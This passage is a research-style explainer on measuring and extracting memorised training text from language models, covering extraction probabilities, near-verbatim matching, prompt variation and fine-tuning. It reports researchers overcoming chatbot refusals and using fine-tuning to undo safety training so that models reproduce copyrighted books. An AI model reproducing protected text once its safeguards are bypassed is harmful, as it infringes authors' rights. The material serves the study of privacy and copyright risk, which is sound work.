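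| Lowest *p_z* counted | Tries for an even chance at each passage | *Harry Potter*, Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter*, Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter*, Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim*, Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 43.26% | 4.40% | 0.08% | 0.12% |
| 10% | 7 | 75.44% | 15.00% | 0.10% | 0.28% |
| 1% | 69 | 90.89% | 25.48% | 0.40% | 0.38% |

Running each prompt 69 times instead of once more than doubles the coverage of *Harry Potter* with Llama 3.1 70B. Even 69 tries per passage produce almost none of *Sandman Slim*. A longer prefix greatly increases coverage for some books. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80% with 800-token ones.

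All three of these models were trained on Books3, so a book's presence in the training data doesn't determine how much of it a model memorises. Size explains only part of the difference, since Llama 1 65B is nearly as large as Llama 3.1 70B. Newer Llama models generally memorised more of a given book than older ones of similar size. Results also differed for models from other companies. On *The Alchemist*, coverage was about 3.9% for DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model and about 5.8% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, though nobody outside those companies knows whether they trained on Books3. Results sometimes varied widely even between books by the same author.

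Even when coverage is high, a user may not be able to get the whole book at once, because every test starts from 50 tokens of the true text. A person would need about half the book to request the other half. The near-complete copy of *Harry Potter* that Llama 3.1 70B generated is stronger evidence that a user could get a book without already having much of its text. The researchers gave the model only the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D", and after the first 3,000 tokens its prompts consisted of its own earlier output. They also inserted the next chapter heading at the ends of chapters, where the model tended to stop.

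That run used beam search instead of sampling. Beam search keeps several continuations going at once, eight in this case, and picks the one with the highest overall probability. It gives the same output every time and can recover from the problem at position 87, because it doesn't have to commit to the first-ranked token. So a *p_z* of 0.1% does not always mean that a tester needs hundreds of tries, since another decoding method may produce the passage in one.

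### Why an average says little about one book

At the same threshold of 0.1%, Llama 3.1 70B reproduced only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3. If all the books were the same length, the model could have memorised 1,200 of them from beginning to end and nothing of the others, or it could have memorised 0.6% of every book, perhaps a few famous lines and the copyright page. A random sample of passages can't show which, because it contains too few passages from any one book.

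The results for the 200 books are closer to the first situation than a low average might suggest. For Llama 3.1 70B, coverage was below 2% for most of them and above 10% for many others. But these figures can't be used to estimate coverage for all of Books3, because the researchers didn't choose half the books at random and picked some of those for their popularity. The only way to find out whether a model has memorised a particular book is to test it on that book.

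### A lower limit on the number of tries

An extraction probability depends on the sampling settings, and a user may choose other settings than the tester did. Liu and colleagues propose a measure that covers the most favourable settings. A model's public interface is (*l*, *b*)-inextractable for a set of protected texts if extracting any stretch of *l* tokens from them takes at least 2ᵇ tries on average. The idea comes from cryptography, which rates a cipher by the work needed to break it. If *p*\* is the highest one-try probability of any protected stretch, then

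$$b = -\log_2 p^*$$

Each extra unit of *b* doubles the average number of tries needed. A *b* of 10 takes about a thousand tries and a *b* of 30 about a billion. A 95% chance of success takes about three times the average.

To find *p*\*, Liu and colleagues use the rank of each true token. If a token ranks third, two others are at least as probable, so its own probability cannot be above one third. Changing the temperature, a setting that makes sampling more or less random, does not change the order of the tokens, and neither does a limit such as top-40. So if *r_t* is the rank of the true token at position *t*, the chance of producing the stretch in one try is at most

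$$\prod_{t=1}^{l}\frac{1}{r_t}$$

In the example from Pythia 12B, 49 of the tokens rank first and one ranks second. The limit is therefore 1/2, which gives a *b* of 1, or two tries on average. With top-40 sampling, the average was about six. To average two tries, a user would have to take the first-ranked token everywhere except at position 87, and choose between the top two there with equal probability. Nobody could know to do this without already having the text. The measure deliberately assumes this knowledge so that real users should need at least as many tries as it gives.

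This caution makes *b* hard to use as a summary, because *b* depends only on the passage that is easiest to reproduce. If greedy decoding reproduces even one protected passage, *b* is zero for the whole set. Pythia 2.8B therefore gets the same score on the Enron emails as a model that recites every one of them. Liu and colleagues also report the share of passages that can be reproduced within a given number of tries. For Llama 3.1 8B and a collection of books, 20% of passages could be reproduced within about 4 billion tries (*b* = 32). For a version further trained to follow instructions and avoid verbatim repetition, the share was 0.4%.

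Even when *b* is high for every passage, the chance that at least one appears can be much higher than the chance for any particular passage. With *M* protected passages, the chance that one try produces at least one of them could be up to *M* times the chance for the most likely passage. If a million passages each need about a billion tries, one of them could still appear about once in a thousand tries.

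The definition is meant to set a limit for any user of the interface, but the proof covers only sampling settings and takes the prompt as given. Liu and colleagues use all of the preceding text as the prompt because nothing worked better in their tests on a fine-tuned GPT-2. A better prompt for another model would lower the true cost. Their estimate also uses ordinary probabilities for tokens that rank below those the interface reveals, and these probabilities can be lower than the limit given by the tokens' ranks.

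The measure also doesn't separate memorised text from predictable text. Liu and colleagues found passages outside the training data that could be extracted in few tries. Conversely, the least probable memorised passages of *The Da Vinci Code* would take about 2⁷⁰ tries, so a high *b* doesn't rule out memorisation. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling a passage extractably memorised only if it is more probable than comparable text the model could not have learned, and some method is almost certain to produce it within a stated number of tries.

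## How should almost exact copies be counted?

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *How much more extraction risk do we find*, gave Llama 1 13B the start of the passage in *The Great Gatsby* that describes Tom and Daisy as careless people. The greedy output matched the next 50 tokens except at the end, where it had an ellipsis instead of a full stop, so it counts as a failure under the exact-match rule.

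Sometimes the model's version is closer to what the author wrote than the target is. The copy of *Gatsby* in Books3 has a typo, "whe Daisy" for "when Daisy". Llama 2 70B writes "when", and its measured chance of producing the passage with the typo is zero. But its chance of producing the passage with at most five tokens changed, added or removed is at least 86.3%.

### Measuring the difference

Two common measures count the differences between an output and a target of the same length. Hamming distance is the number of positions at which the tokens differ. Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of edits that turns one text into the other, where an edit replaces, inserts or deletes one token. Suppose the target is "the cat sat on the mat", the output is "so the cat sat on the", and each word is one token. The shared words appear one place later in the output, so no position matches and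 the Hamming distance is 6. The Levenshtein distance is 2, because deleting "so" and adding "mat" at the end gives the target. Levenshtein distance is usually the better choice for copied text, because one extra comma doesn't make everything after it count as wrong.

A tester then chooses a tolerance ε, the largest distance that still counts as a match. Xiong and colleagues describe a version that divides the distance by the length of the text. Five edits in 50 tokens is 10%, the proportion Google allowed in its test of VaultGemma.

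With greedy decoding, a tolerance costs almost nothing to apply, because there is only one output to compare with the target. With sampling, many different outputs can count as matches, and the tester needs their combined probability. The near-verbatim extraction probability is the sum over every continuation *v* within distance ε of the true suffix *s*:

$$p_{z,\varepsilon} = \sum_{v\,:\,d(v,s)\le\varepsilon} P(v \mid \text{prefix})$$

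When ε is 0, the sum has one term and equals *p_z*, the extraction probability for the exact text.

In the passage about Tom and Daisy, the exact text has a probability of 14.31% with top-40 sampling. The version with the ellipsis has 14.77%, and another, two edits away from the exact text, has 6.71%. These three add up to 35.79%, and there are many other close versions.

### Why the sum is hard to compute

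The number of continuations to check grows very quickly. For a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the number of 50-token continuations with at most two replaced tokens is

$$1+\binom{50}{1}31{,}999+\binom{50}{2}31{,}999^2 \approx 1.25\times10^{12}$$

Computing the probability of each almost exact copy would take more than a trillion passes through the model for a single passage. Nearly all of those passes would be wasted on continuations with practically no chance of appearing, such as the true text with "jazz" in place of "the".

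The tester could instead sample *M* outputs and calculate the fraction that fall within the tolerance. If the true probability is *p*, this estimate has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*M*). To keep the standard error to at most a fraction η of *p*, the tester needs about 1/(η²*p*) samples. When *p* = 0.001, a standard error of 10% of *p* requires about 100,000 samples per passage, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one match requires about 3,000.

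### Decoding-constrained beam search

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* presents a cheaper method. It adapts beam search so that each continuation has the probability it would have under the chosen sampling settings. With top-40 sampling and a beam of 20 continuations, the steps are:

1. For each continuation in the beam, compute the probabilities of the 40 most probable next tokens and rescale them to add up to 1. At the start, the beam contains only the prefix.
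2. Extend each continuation by each of its 40 tokens and multiply the probabilities. A full beam gives 800 candidates.
3. Keep the 20 most probable candidates and drop the others.
4. Repeat until the continuations are 50 tokens long, but keep all 800 candidates at the last step.
5. Discard the candidates that are more than five edits from the true suffix and add up the probabilities of the rest.

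The result is a lower bound on the near-verbatim extraction probability. Each probability in the sum is exact and no continuation is counted twice, so the only possible error is omitting some matching continuations. For the passage about Tom and Daisy, the bound is 71.6%. Sampling from that prompt reproduces the passage exactly about one time in seven, and with at most five edits at least five times in seven.

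The search takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples. On one *Gatsby* passage with Llama 2 7B, it gave a bound of about 1%, which was 89.4% of the estimate from sampling 10,000 outputs at a time. Twenty ordinary samples for the passage produced no matches.

A search that drops most candidates at every step can still find so much because a continuation of 50 tokens can only be fairly probable if nearly every token in it is very probable. As in the test of the 200 books, a total probability of 0.001 requires an average of about 0.87 per token. At most three of the 50 tokens can have a probability as low as 0.1, because three of them already bring the product down to 0.001. A token that doesn't rank first has a probability of at most one half, so at most nine tokens can rank below first. A continuation this probable therefore mostly follows the model's top-ranked tokens, which is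 where the search looks. A continuation with a probability above 1/21, or about 4.8%, can never drop out of a beam of 20, because at most 20 continuations of the same length can be that probable.

The argument is weaker when the total consists of many individually improbable continuations, since the search may drop most of them. This happened with *The Da Vinci Code* and Llama 3.1 70B. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues found that allowing five edits raised the share of the book likely to appear within 100,000 tries from 12.3% to 18.7%. At the much lower probabilities that still indicate memorisation, allowing the edits lowered the measured share from 68.5% to 51.5%. The true near-verbatim share can't be lower than the exact one, so the search must have missed a large part of it.

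A variant of the search also drops any continuation that can no longer end within five edits of the target, which leaves more room in the beam for possible matches. The variant isn't guaranteed to find more matches, but it consistently did in the experiments, and it was faster.

### How many more passages count

The researchers tested OLMo 2 32B on the first 100 tokens of 10,000 Wikipedia entries from its training data. As a negative control, they used 5,000 entries created after that data ended. In the sampling tests, a passage counted if its probability was at least 0.1%:

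| Test | Training entries | Later entries |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, exact | 0.61% | 0.02% |
| Sampling, exact | 1.42% | 0.04% |
| Greedy, up to five edits | 1.62% | 0.06% |
| Sampling, up to five edits | 2.57% | 0.10% |

The last figure in the control column comes from five entries, all of which contain standard wording that was on the web before the model's training data ended. One example is a description of Philippine provincial elections that appears on about 80 Wikipedia pages. The model probably memorised the wording in all five, so the tolerance seems to have added few or no false positives here.

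The 1.42% is slightly too low because it also comes from the beam search. Computing the exact probabilities directly gives 1.61%, almost the same as the greedy rate with five edits allowed. A developer who already runs the standard greedy test could therefore raise its count about as much by allowing five edits in the same outputs as by switching to sampling.

However, part of the difference between 0.61% and 2.57% comes from changing what counts as a success, so the full difference is not an elicitation gap. If the rule stays the same, the gap between one greedy run and sampling is 1.00 percentage point for exact matches and at least 0.95 for matches within five edits. In this test, both methods found more memorised text under the looser rule, but the amount that the single greedy run missed hardly changed.

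The effect was larger for *The Great Gatsby* and Llama 2 70B. Of 13,390 overlapping passages, 2,718 passed with exact wording and another 1,606 passed only when the search allowed up to five edits. For 1,289 of those 1,606, the search found zero probability for the exact text. Many were far above the threshold, with an average near-verbatim probability of 8.6%. None of the 10,457 passages from the negative control, a book published in 2025, passed under either rule.

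The tolerance may have added only about 1,520 of the 1,606 passages, because direct computation found 86 exact matches that the search had missed. The passages also start every 20 characters, and a 50-token suffix is roughly 200 characters long, so one typo or unusual dash in the Books3 copy can account for about ten passages. The wording therefore differed in far fewer separate places than the number of passages suggests.

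Most of the differences were in spelling, spacing and punctuation. The model may have trained on several editions of the book, or it may have memorized the words but punctuated them more conventionally. In a passage of Virginia Woolf's *Orlando* that quotes *Gulliver's Travels*, for example, Llama 2 70B changed "bribing, flattering or pimping" to "bribing, flattering, or pimping".

How much we miss by counting only exact copies depends on the text and the model. For Pythia 12B and the Enron emails, the exact text made up about 62% of the probability of producing a near-verbatim copy of the median extracted passage, and allowing five edits raised the extraction rate only from 6.52% to 7.80%. For OLMo 2 7B and Wikipedia, the corresponding share was 0.03%.

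A near-verbatim match in a smaller model can also be an early sign of exact memorisation in a larger one. On *Gatsby*, 76 passages passed only when edits were allowed in Llama 2 7B, and 31 of them passed exactly in the 13B version. Of the 208 such passages in the 13B version, 106 passed exactly in the 70B version.

### When only a few tokens fail to rank first

Another way to describe incomplete memorisation is to count the tokens that would need correcting during greedy decoding. Chen and Shokri (2026) call this *k*/*n*-correction in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*. For a suffix of *n* tokens, *k* is the number of true tokens that the model does not rank first when given the true text before them. In their example, the training text is "Alice's ID is 123 456 789". Given the text up to 456, the model continues with 666. If the first 6 is corrected to a 7, the model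 completes the number with 89. Only one of the last three digits needs correcting, so *k* is 1 and *n* is 3.

This differs from counting edits in the output, because the model is given the correct token after every mistake. In the earlier Pythia 12B example, *k* was only 1 out of 50, but the greedy output never returned to the passage. If the mistake had come early enough, the output would have failed a near-verbatim test too.

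Chen and Shokri measured *k* for the last 10 tokens of 7,000 passages from seven parts of the Pile. With Pythia 6.9B, *k* was 0 for 10.5% of the passages and 1 or 2 for another 18.7%. They describe all passages with *k* above 0 as partially memorised. That label is too broad, because it includes passages where only one of the ten tokens ranked first, and any good model ranks some tokens first in text it has never seen. They also had no negative control, and even a complete match may be predictable when it is only 10 tokens long.

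They also tried to recover the missing tokens without knowing the true text, using a method they call membership decoding. It compares the model with a much smaller one from the same family, which has memorised less. At each step, it looks at the model's 20 most probable tokens and picks the one with the highest score,

$$\frac{2P}{1.5R+0.5}$$

where *P* is the token's probability in the large model and *R* its probability in the small one. Suppose a common word has a probability of 50% in the large model and 60% in the small one, while a rarer word has 40% and 10%. Greedy decoding picks the common word. The scores are 0.71 for the common word and 1.23 for the rarer one, so membership decoding picks the rarer word, which the large model favours much more than ordinary usage would explain.

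The method rarely worked on whole suffixes. Across five sizes of Pythia, it recovered on average 5% to 9% of the suffixes with *k* = 1 and less than 1% of those with *k* = 2. It also failed on 12% to 16% of the suffixes that greedy decoding gets right, so it is more useful as an addition to greedy decoding than as a replacement. In a separate test of places where greedy decoding had gone wrong, the true token was among the 20 most probable in 72% to 82% of cases, depending on the type of text, so the difficulty was usually in telling which of the 20 it was.

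### What a larger tolerance gives up

How much an edit matters depends on the text. Correcting "whe" to "when" counts as one edit, and changing a year from 1988 to 1984 may too. In a novel, neither change makes much difference to whether the output is a copy. But in a medical record or a phone number, a single wrong token can make the output useless to someone looking for the information, and five edits may be enough to replace the whole phone number. A test for private information should therefore require an exact match on the sensitive part, even if it allows changes in the surrounding text.

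A near-verbatim match also supports a weaker claim about the training data than an exact match does. Cooper and colleagues point out that it shows only that the model memorised the passage or something within the chosen distance of it.

A larger tolerance also raises the risk of false positives. If the tolerance is as large as the suffix, every output matches and every passage has a probability of 100%. Allowing five edits in 50 tokens caused little trouble with Wikipedia and novels, but computer code is more formulaic. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) counted a completed Python function as near-verbatim if it scored at least 0.75 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences. OLMo 3 32B reached that score on 1.6% of functions from its training data, and a reference model without that training reached it on 1.2%. Only 0.5% of the functions were near-verbatim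 for OLMo but not for the reference model, so less than a third of OLMo's apparent copies counted as memorised.

Researchers in this field would generally rather miss real cases than report false ones. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* describes a false claim of memorisation as far worse than an undercount. On that view, a tester can raise the tolerance only as long as the negative control's score at the same tolerance stays close to zero.

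## How much depends on the prompt?

A model can reproduce a passage after one prompt and fail to after another, even if the tester changes nothing else. In most of the tests described so far, the prompt was the 50 tokens just before the target passage. A tester could instead use a longer or shorter prefix, start from another place in the text, or write an ordinary request for the passage.

### Where the prefix starts

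Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, trained their own models, so they knew what text each model had trained on and where in its input that text appeared. About 2% of the training data came from Project Gutenberg books and the rest from educational web pages. They divided the books into segments of 8,192 tokens, the most the models could process at once, and repeated some groups of 500 segments up to 128 times.

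The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, needed only a short prompt. It was given the first 50 tokens (about 40 words) of segments that occurred 128 times. For 248 of those segments, it produced the next 8,000 tokens (roughly 6,000 words) without an error.

Recall dropped sharply when the prefix began even 64 tokens later in the segment, and a longer prefix recovered only part of the loss. Xu and colleagues think the models rely heavily on the first tokens of their input to retrieve a memorised text. The special marker that opens each document doesn't seem to be the reason, because a model trained with that marker hidden did about equally well when prompted from the start of a segment.

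The effect may be weaker in ordinary training data, where different copies of a novel may be divided at different points. In this experiment, each segment always began at the same word. But a failure from one starting point is poor evidence that the model would fail from another, which is why the study of 200 books started a new test every 10 characters.

Recall usually improves when the target stays fixed and the tester adds more of the text before it, as it did for *Beloved*. One result seems to contradict this, because longer prefixes made recall worse in the two smaller models. But those prefixes all began at the start of the segment, so a longer one also moved the target further into the segment, and the model had to produce different words.

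### Passages that go against the average

On average, longer prefixes and larger models reproduce more training text. In *Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Tiwari and Suh (2024) checked whether this holds for each passage. They computed the extraction probability of thousands of targets, some 50 tokens long and others four-token names. They varied the prefix length from 10 to 50 tokens and the size of the model, Meta's OPT, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters.

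Depending on the test, 30.4% to 41.5% of the sequences were easier to extract with a shorter prefix or a smaller model, and were most probable at an intermediate setting, such as a 30-token prefix. The range in the detailed results for model size starts slightly lower, at 27.4%. About another 4% of the 50-token targets were less probable after a 50-token prefix than after a 10-token one.

In one example, a news passage about Iran's nuclear programme stops after "Foreign Minister", and the next words are "Heiko Maas", the German minister's name. The smallest OPT model gave the name a probability of 46%, higher than any larger version.

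"Easier" here means only that the probability was higher, even if it was still tiny. In another example, the most favourable model size gave a piece of computer code a probability of about 1 in 85 million, so hardly any user would see it. The percentages also look less surprising given that there were five prefix lengths, because 80% of sequences would favour a prefix shorter than the longest one even if length made no difference. Tiwari and Suh also had no negative control, and the probability of text that a model never trained on may vary in the same way. Their result is a good reason not to judge a passage from one prefix length, but it doesn't mean that a tester could extract a third of all passages by shortening the prompt.

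### Pooling the results of several prompts

If different prompts bring out different passages, a tester can run them all and count a passage as extracted when any of them works. More, Ganesh and Farnadi, in *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks*, call this composite discoverable memorisation. For a prefix *p* with the true continuation *x*, the score is

$$\max_{i,j}\ \mathbf{1}[\text{Gen}_i(F_j(p)) = x]$$

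Here Gen*ᵢ* is one of the models and *Fⱼ* is one way of changing the prefix, such as cutting it short. The score is 1 if at least one combination produces the continuation exactly, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a 500-token prefix brings out 10 of 100 passages and a 50-token prefix brings out 8, with 6 passages in common. Together they bring out 12. If the 500-token prefix is the simple prompt, the elicitation gap is zero because the shorter prefix alone does worse. If the tester also counts running both prompts as a method, the gap is 2 percentage points.

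More and colleagues tested how much extraction depends on the prompt, using 100,000 passages from the training data of the Pythia models. Their basic test used a 50-token prefix and a late checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) of Pythia 6.9B. Changing the prompt extracted over 20% more text, a relative increase such as from 5% of passages to 6%. Combining results from different prefix lengths extracted more than even the 500-token prefix did alone. Removing random tokens from the prefix greatly lowered the extraction rate, but the model produced a few passages only after such a change.

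Pooling across checkpoints raised the rate by up to 1.5 times over a single checkpoint. Varying two things at once, such as prefix length and model size, gave a pooled rate two to three times that of the basic test. Varying prefix length, model size and checkpoint together raised it further, though by less each time. The pattern also held for models trained on data without duplicates, although those models reproduced less text overall.

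Only the gain from changing the prompt shows what a single prompt misses in one model. The larger gains come from combining results across different sets of weights. If Pythia 1B reproduces a passage and Pythia 12B does not, the passage may be missing from the larger model. The combined figure is more useful for finding out whether a text can leak from any of a company's released models.

One objection is that every text would appear if the tester tried enough prompts. More and colleagues reply that earlier researchers could not get a model to produce text it hadn't learned, even after optimising the prompt. That reply is reasonable for exact copies of 50 tokens, which rarely appear by chance, but less convincing for their test on personal data, where they looked for 2,000 details such as names. The best single model produced 22.16% of them, five model sizes together 30.97%, and several checkpoints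 together 33.07%. A detail counted if it appeared anywhere in the next 100 tokens, so every extra output was another chance for a common name to appear by chance. The researchers report no negative control for this test.

### When another model writes the prompts

A prefix from the training data may be a poor prompt for a chat model. Kassem, Mahmoud and colleagues (2024), in *Alpaca against Vicuna*, had other models write instructions instead. OpenAI's GPT-4 turned a training passage into a request, and a smaller model called Zephyr wrote 24 new versions of it. The researchers ran them all on the chat model under test, kept the one with the best score and repeated the process, for three rounds in total. The score was

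$$\alpha\,L(\text{output},s)-(1-\alpha)\,L(\text{prompt},s)$$

where *s* is the true suffix, *L* measures how many words two texts share in the same order, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term rewards an output that resembles the suffix. The second penalises a prompt that does, because otherwise the best prompt would be the passage itself with a request to repeat it.

The new prompts produced 23.7% more overlap with the training data than the ordinary prefix did. For passages from books, the chat model Tulu scored 0.233 with the new prompts and 0.172 with the prefix, on a scale where 1 means the output contains the whole suffix in order. Chat models seemed to reveal less training text than their base models with the ordinary prefix, but they revealed more with the new prompts. Kassem and colleagues do not conclude that chat models repeat more training text in normal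 use.

The prompts did not contain the answer word for word. For the book passages, the prompts' overlap with the suffix was 0.079, slightly lower than the original prefix's 0.093. But GPT-4 normally read the whole passage before writing the first request, and a description can reveal names and events without copying a sentence. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* illustrates this with an invented plot summary in which Frodo and Sam decide one night to go down to a marsh. A model that expands the summary may write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" and match eight words of a book it has never trained on.

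Kassem and colleagues got about equally good results when they wrote the first request from the prefix alone, so the suffix in GPT-4's instructions was probably not the main cause of those results. They also found an average overlap of 23.3% for books in the training data and 16.7% for books outside it, so the method scored more than two thirds as high on books that the model could not have memorised.

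The measure is also loose, because it counts shared words that aren't next to each other. Using other texts, Xu and colleagues found that even unrelated passages scored about 0.18 on the same kind of measure. The new prompts also had 72 chances to produce a good match, while the prefix had one. The study is fair evidence that a plain prefix understates what a chat model has learned, although an overlap of 0.233 is far from a copy.

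### Whole books from commercial systems

The evidence is much stronger when a short prompt produces thousands of words of a book in the right order. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried this with four commercial systems in August and September 2025. They used 13 books, most of which Llama 3.1 70B had memorised heavily, according to the earlier study of open models.

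The researchers gave the system a sentence or two from the opening of a book and asked it to continue the text exactly. If the answer was close enough to the original, they asked it to continue again, often hundreds of times. They supplied no more of the book, and each new request included the system's own earlier answers as a long prefix. This can keep a correct copy going, but if the answers drift away from the book, later requests contain less and less of the true text to continue from.

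The researchers limited the first answer to 1,000 tokens, about 1% of the first Harry Potter book. They therefore had to repeat the request to test whether a system could reproduce most of the book.

To score the combined output, they used near-verbatim recall, or nv-recall, which they compute in four steps:

1. Find runs of identical words that occur in the same order in the book and the output.
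2. Join runs with gaps of at most two words between them, and drop any result shorter than 20 words.
3. Join the remaining runs across gaps of up to 10 words, and drop any result shorter than 100 words.
4. Add up the matching words, *m*, and divide by the number of words in the book, |*B*|.

$$\text{nv-recall}=\frac{m}{|B|}$$

Words in the gaps don't count, and a passage that the system repeats counts once. Text in the wrong order may not count at all. In one 150-word passage from *Frankenstein*, 141 words count. The minimum of 100 words is more than twice the length of the suffix in the standard test.

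For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the direct request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, and the researchers had to overcome those refusals.

| System | Refusals overcome first | nv-recall | Longest matching passage | Cost of the requests to continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | yes | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | no | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
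| Grok 3 | no | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | yes | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

A more detailed table in the paper gives slightly lower scores, from 92.3% for Claude to 3.9% for GPT-4.1.

These are some of the highest scores in the study. In 34 of the 45 main runs, nv-recall was at most 10%. Claude also reproduced at least 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, but only 0.1% of *Catch-22*. A low percentage can still be a lot of text. Grok's 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* is about 3,700 words.

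A high score doesn't always mean a clean copy either, because nv-recall doesn't count what the system writes outside the matching text. Claude scored 70.2% on *The Hobbit*, but about 100,000 of the 167,000 words it produced fell outside the matching text.

Ahmed and colleagues do not rank the systems, and their table does not support a ranking. They chose different settings for each system to get as much text as possible, and they usually report one run per book. For Gemini, they tried several settings on this Harry Potter book and kept the best, so 76.8% is higher than a typical run would give. We can also infer little about books in general from thirteen books, most of which were chosen because another model had memorised them.

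### Missing cues, refusals and filters

A system can score low on a book it has memorised. The prompt may lack the right cue, the model may refuse, or a separate filter may remove the text before it reaches the user.

When a cue is missing, the system usually writes something else. GPT-4.1 continued the opening of *A Game of Thrones* with the right characters and much the same fight, but in different words, and scored close to zero. As with *Sandman Slim*, this doesn't show whether the model had memorised the wording. The researchers got more text from GPT-4.1 when they started new runs from the first sentence of each chapter than when they started only from the opening of the book. They also made more attempts after refusals in those runs, so the new starting points may not explain the whole increase.

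A refusal can stop a model while it is still reproducing a book accurately. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first Harry Potter chapter, so its score of 4.0% mostly reflects where it stopped. Of the 4,315 words it wrote, 3,182 (74%) counted as near-verbatim. The same calculation gives 80% for Gemini's much longer output. The comparison is rough, since the opening chapter may be easier to reproduce than the rest, but it suggests that GPT-4.1 might have scored far higher if it had continued. Grok reproduced *1984* word for word until it refused the 24th request to continue, which left its score for the book at 9.6%.

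Refusals can also limit the score in a test of many short passages. When Kassem and colleagues gave GPT-4o the openings of 300 passages from Harry Potter books, it refused 26.19% of the time. If a tester counted those refusals as failures to remember, the measured recall rate could not exceed 74%, even if the model had memorised every passage.

An output filter may stop the user from receiving text that the model has produced. In early tests, Gemini's interface sometimes returned an empty answer with a link to information about its safeguards against reciting copyrighted material. Such an answer may even be a sign that the model has memorised the text, whereas a refusal can be a response to the request alone.

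A tester can recognise most refusals and filter notices, but it is much harder to tell whether a system has not memorised a text or was given the wrong cue. All four systems failed to continue the opening of *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel by Courtney Milan. They also failed on the negative control, a novel published in July 2025, after their training data ended. The control was almost certainly absent from the training data, but the systems may have memorised *The Duchess War* and needed a different cue. A tester with access to the weights could compute the probability of the book's next words, but these systems returned only text.

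## What does fine-tuning bring out, and was it there before?

When a chat model doesn't reproduce a text, a tester can change the prompt or fine-tune the model on a few hundred or a few thousand new examples. Some companies let customers pay to fine-tune a commercial model without access to its weights. If the fine-tuned model recites long passages from a novel that wasn't among the new examples, it probably memorised them during its original training.

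### Why training on other material can restore recall

Chat training changes which outputs are probable, but it doesn't necessarily erase texts that the weights already encode. Further training can make those texts probable again, even if the new examples are unrelated to them.

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (2025), Nasr, Rando and colleagues fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public interface. This weakened the effects of its chat training, and the model then produced pieces of *New York Times* articles. They counted an output as extracted only if at least 50 tokens matched.

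A success of this kind shows that the original model had memorised the text only if the text could not have come from anywhere else. The fine-tuning examples must not contain it, the prompt must not supply it, and the match must be too long to be a lucky guess.

Searching the fine-tuning examples for exact copies of a passage is not enough, because a model can also learn the passage from altered versions. A novel may also share characters and favourite phrases with its author's other books, so it is safer to fine-tune on one author and test on another. Researchers also fine-tune models to bring out facts and skills, but this is weaker evidence that the model had them before, because new examples can teach a skill much more easily than they can teach the wording of a novel they do not contain.

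### Trained on Murakami, tested on Atwood

In the largest experiment of this kind, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (*Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, 2026) fine-tuned three chat models from 2024 and 2025 (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1) to expand plot summaries into full prose. They then gave the models summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data.

Three models were each tested on 81 books, giving 243 results. For 30 of the books, the fine-tuning examples came from other books by the same author. For the other 51, by 32 authors including Margaret Atwood and Stephen King, the examples came only from novels by Haruki Murakami.

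The researchers divided each test book into excerpts, typically of 300 to 500 words, and had GPT-4o write a summary about half as long as each excerpt. From each summary, the fine-tuned model wrote 100 versions of the excerpt. To score a book, they used a measure called book memorisation coverage, or bmc@5:

1. Find every run of at least five consecutive words that appears in both an output and the book, anywhere in the book.
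2. Remove any stretch of five or more words that also appears in the prompt, and drop what remains if it is shorter than five words.
3. Mark the surviving words as covered, and combine the marks from all the outputs.
4. Divide the number of covered words by the length of the book.

$$\text{bmc@5}=\frac{\text{words of the book covered by at least one match}}{\text{all words of the book}}$$

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's average score was 7.36%, and its longest exact run was 26 words. After fine-tuning, the three models averaged 35.24% when trained on the same author and 48.54% when trained on Murakami. The two settings used different books, and the second included bestsellers such as *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*, so the higher average doesn't show that training on an unrelated author works better. When Liu and colleagues replaced Murakami with randomly chosen authors for five of the test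 books, coverage changed by only about 3% on average.

The highest scores were 91.88% for *Coraline* and 85.92% for *Twilight*, both with GPT-4o, and 85.11% for *Sapiens* with Gemini. The paper's headline claim that models reproduce up to 85–90% of a book comes from these scores. The longest passage reproduced exactly in a single output was 467 words of *The Hunger Games*, prompted only by a summary.

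The researchers also measured coverage for models based on Llama 3.1 405B, the largest in Meta's Llama 3.1 family. Coverage was 92.0% for the base model, between 10.5% and 24.5% after chat training, and between 49.7% and 80.3% after fine-tuning. If we count prompting the chat model as the simple prompt, the elicitation gap is at least 25 percentage points, whichever of the other scores we compare it with. The base model scored highest without any training on the new examples. This suggests that chat training hid text that was already in the weights and that fine-tuning brought part of it back.

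### Real novels and synthetic stories

Perhaps any practice at expanding summaries would raise the score. To check, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 5,736 short stories written by a GPT model, the same number of examples as in the Murakami training, and tested them on Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*:

| Model | Coverage after synthetic stories | Longest run | Coverage after Murakami | Longest run |
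|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.4% | 18 words | 72.3% | 425 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.2% | 64 words | 70.8% | 326 words |
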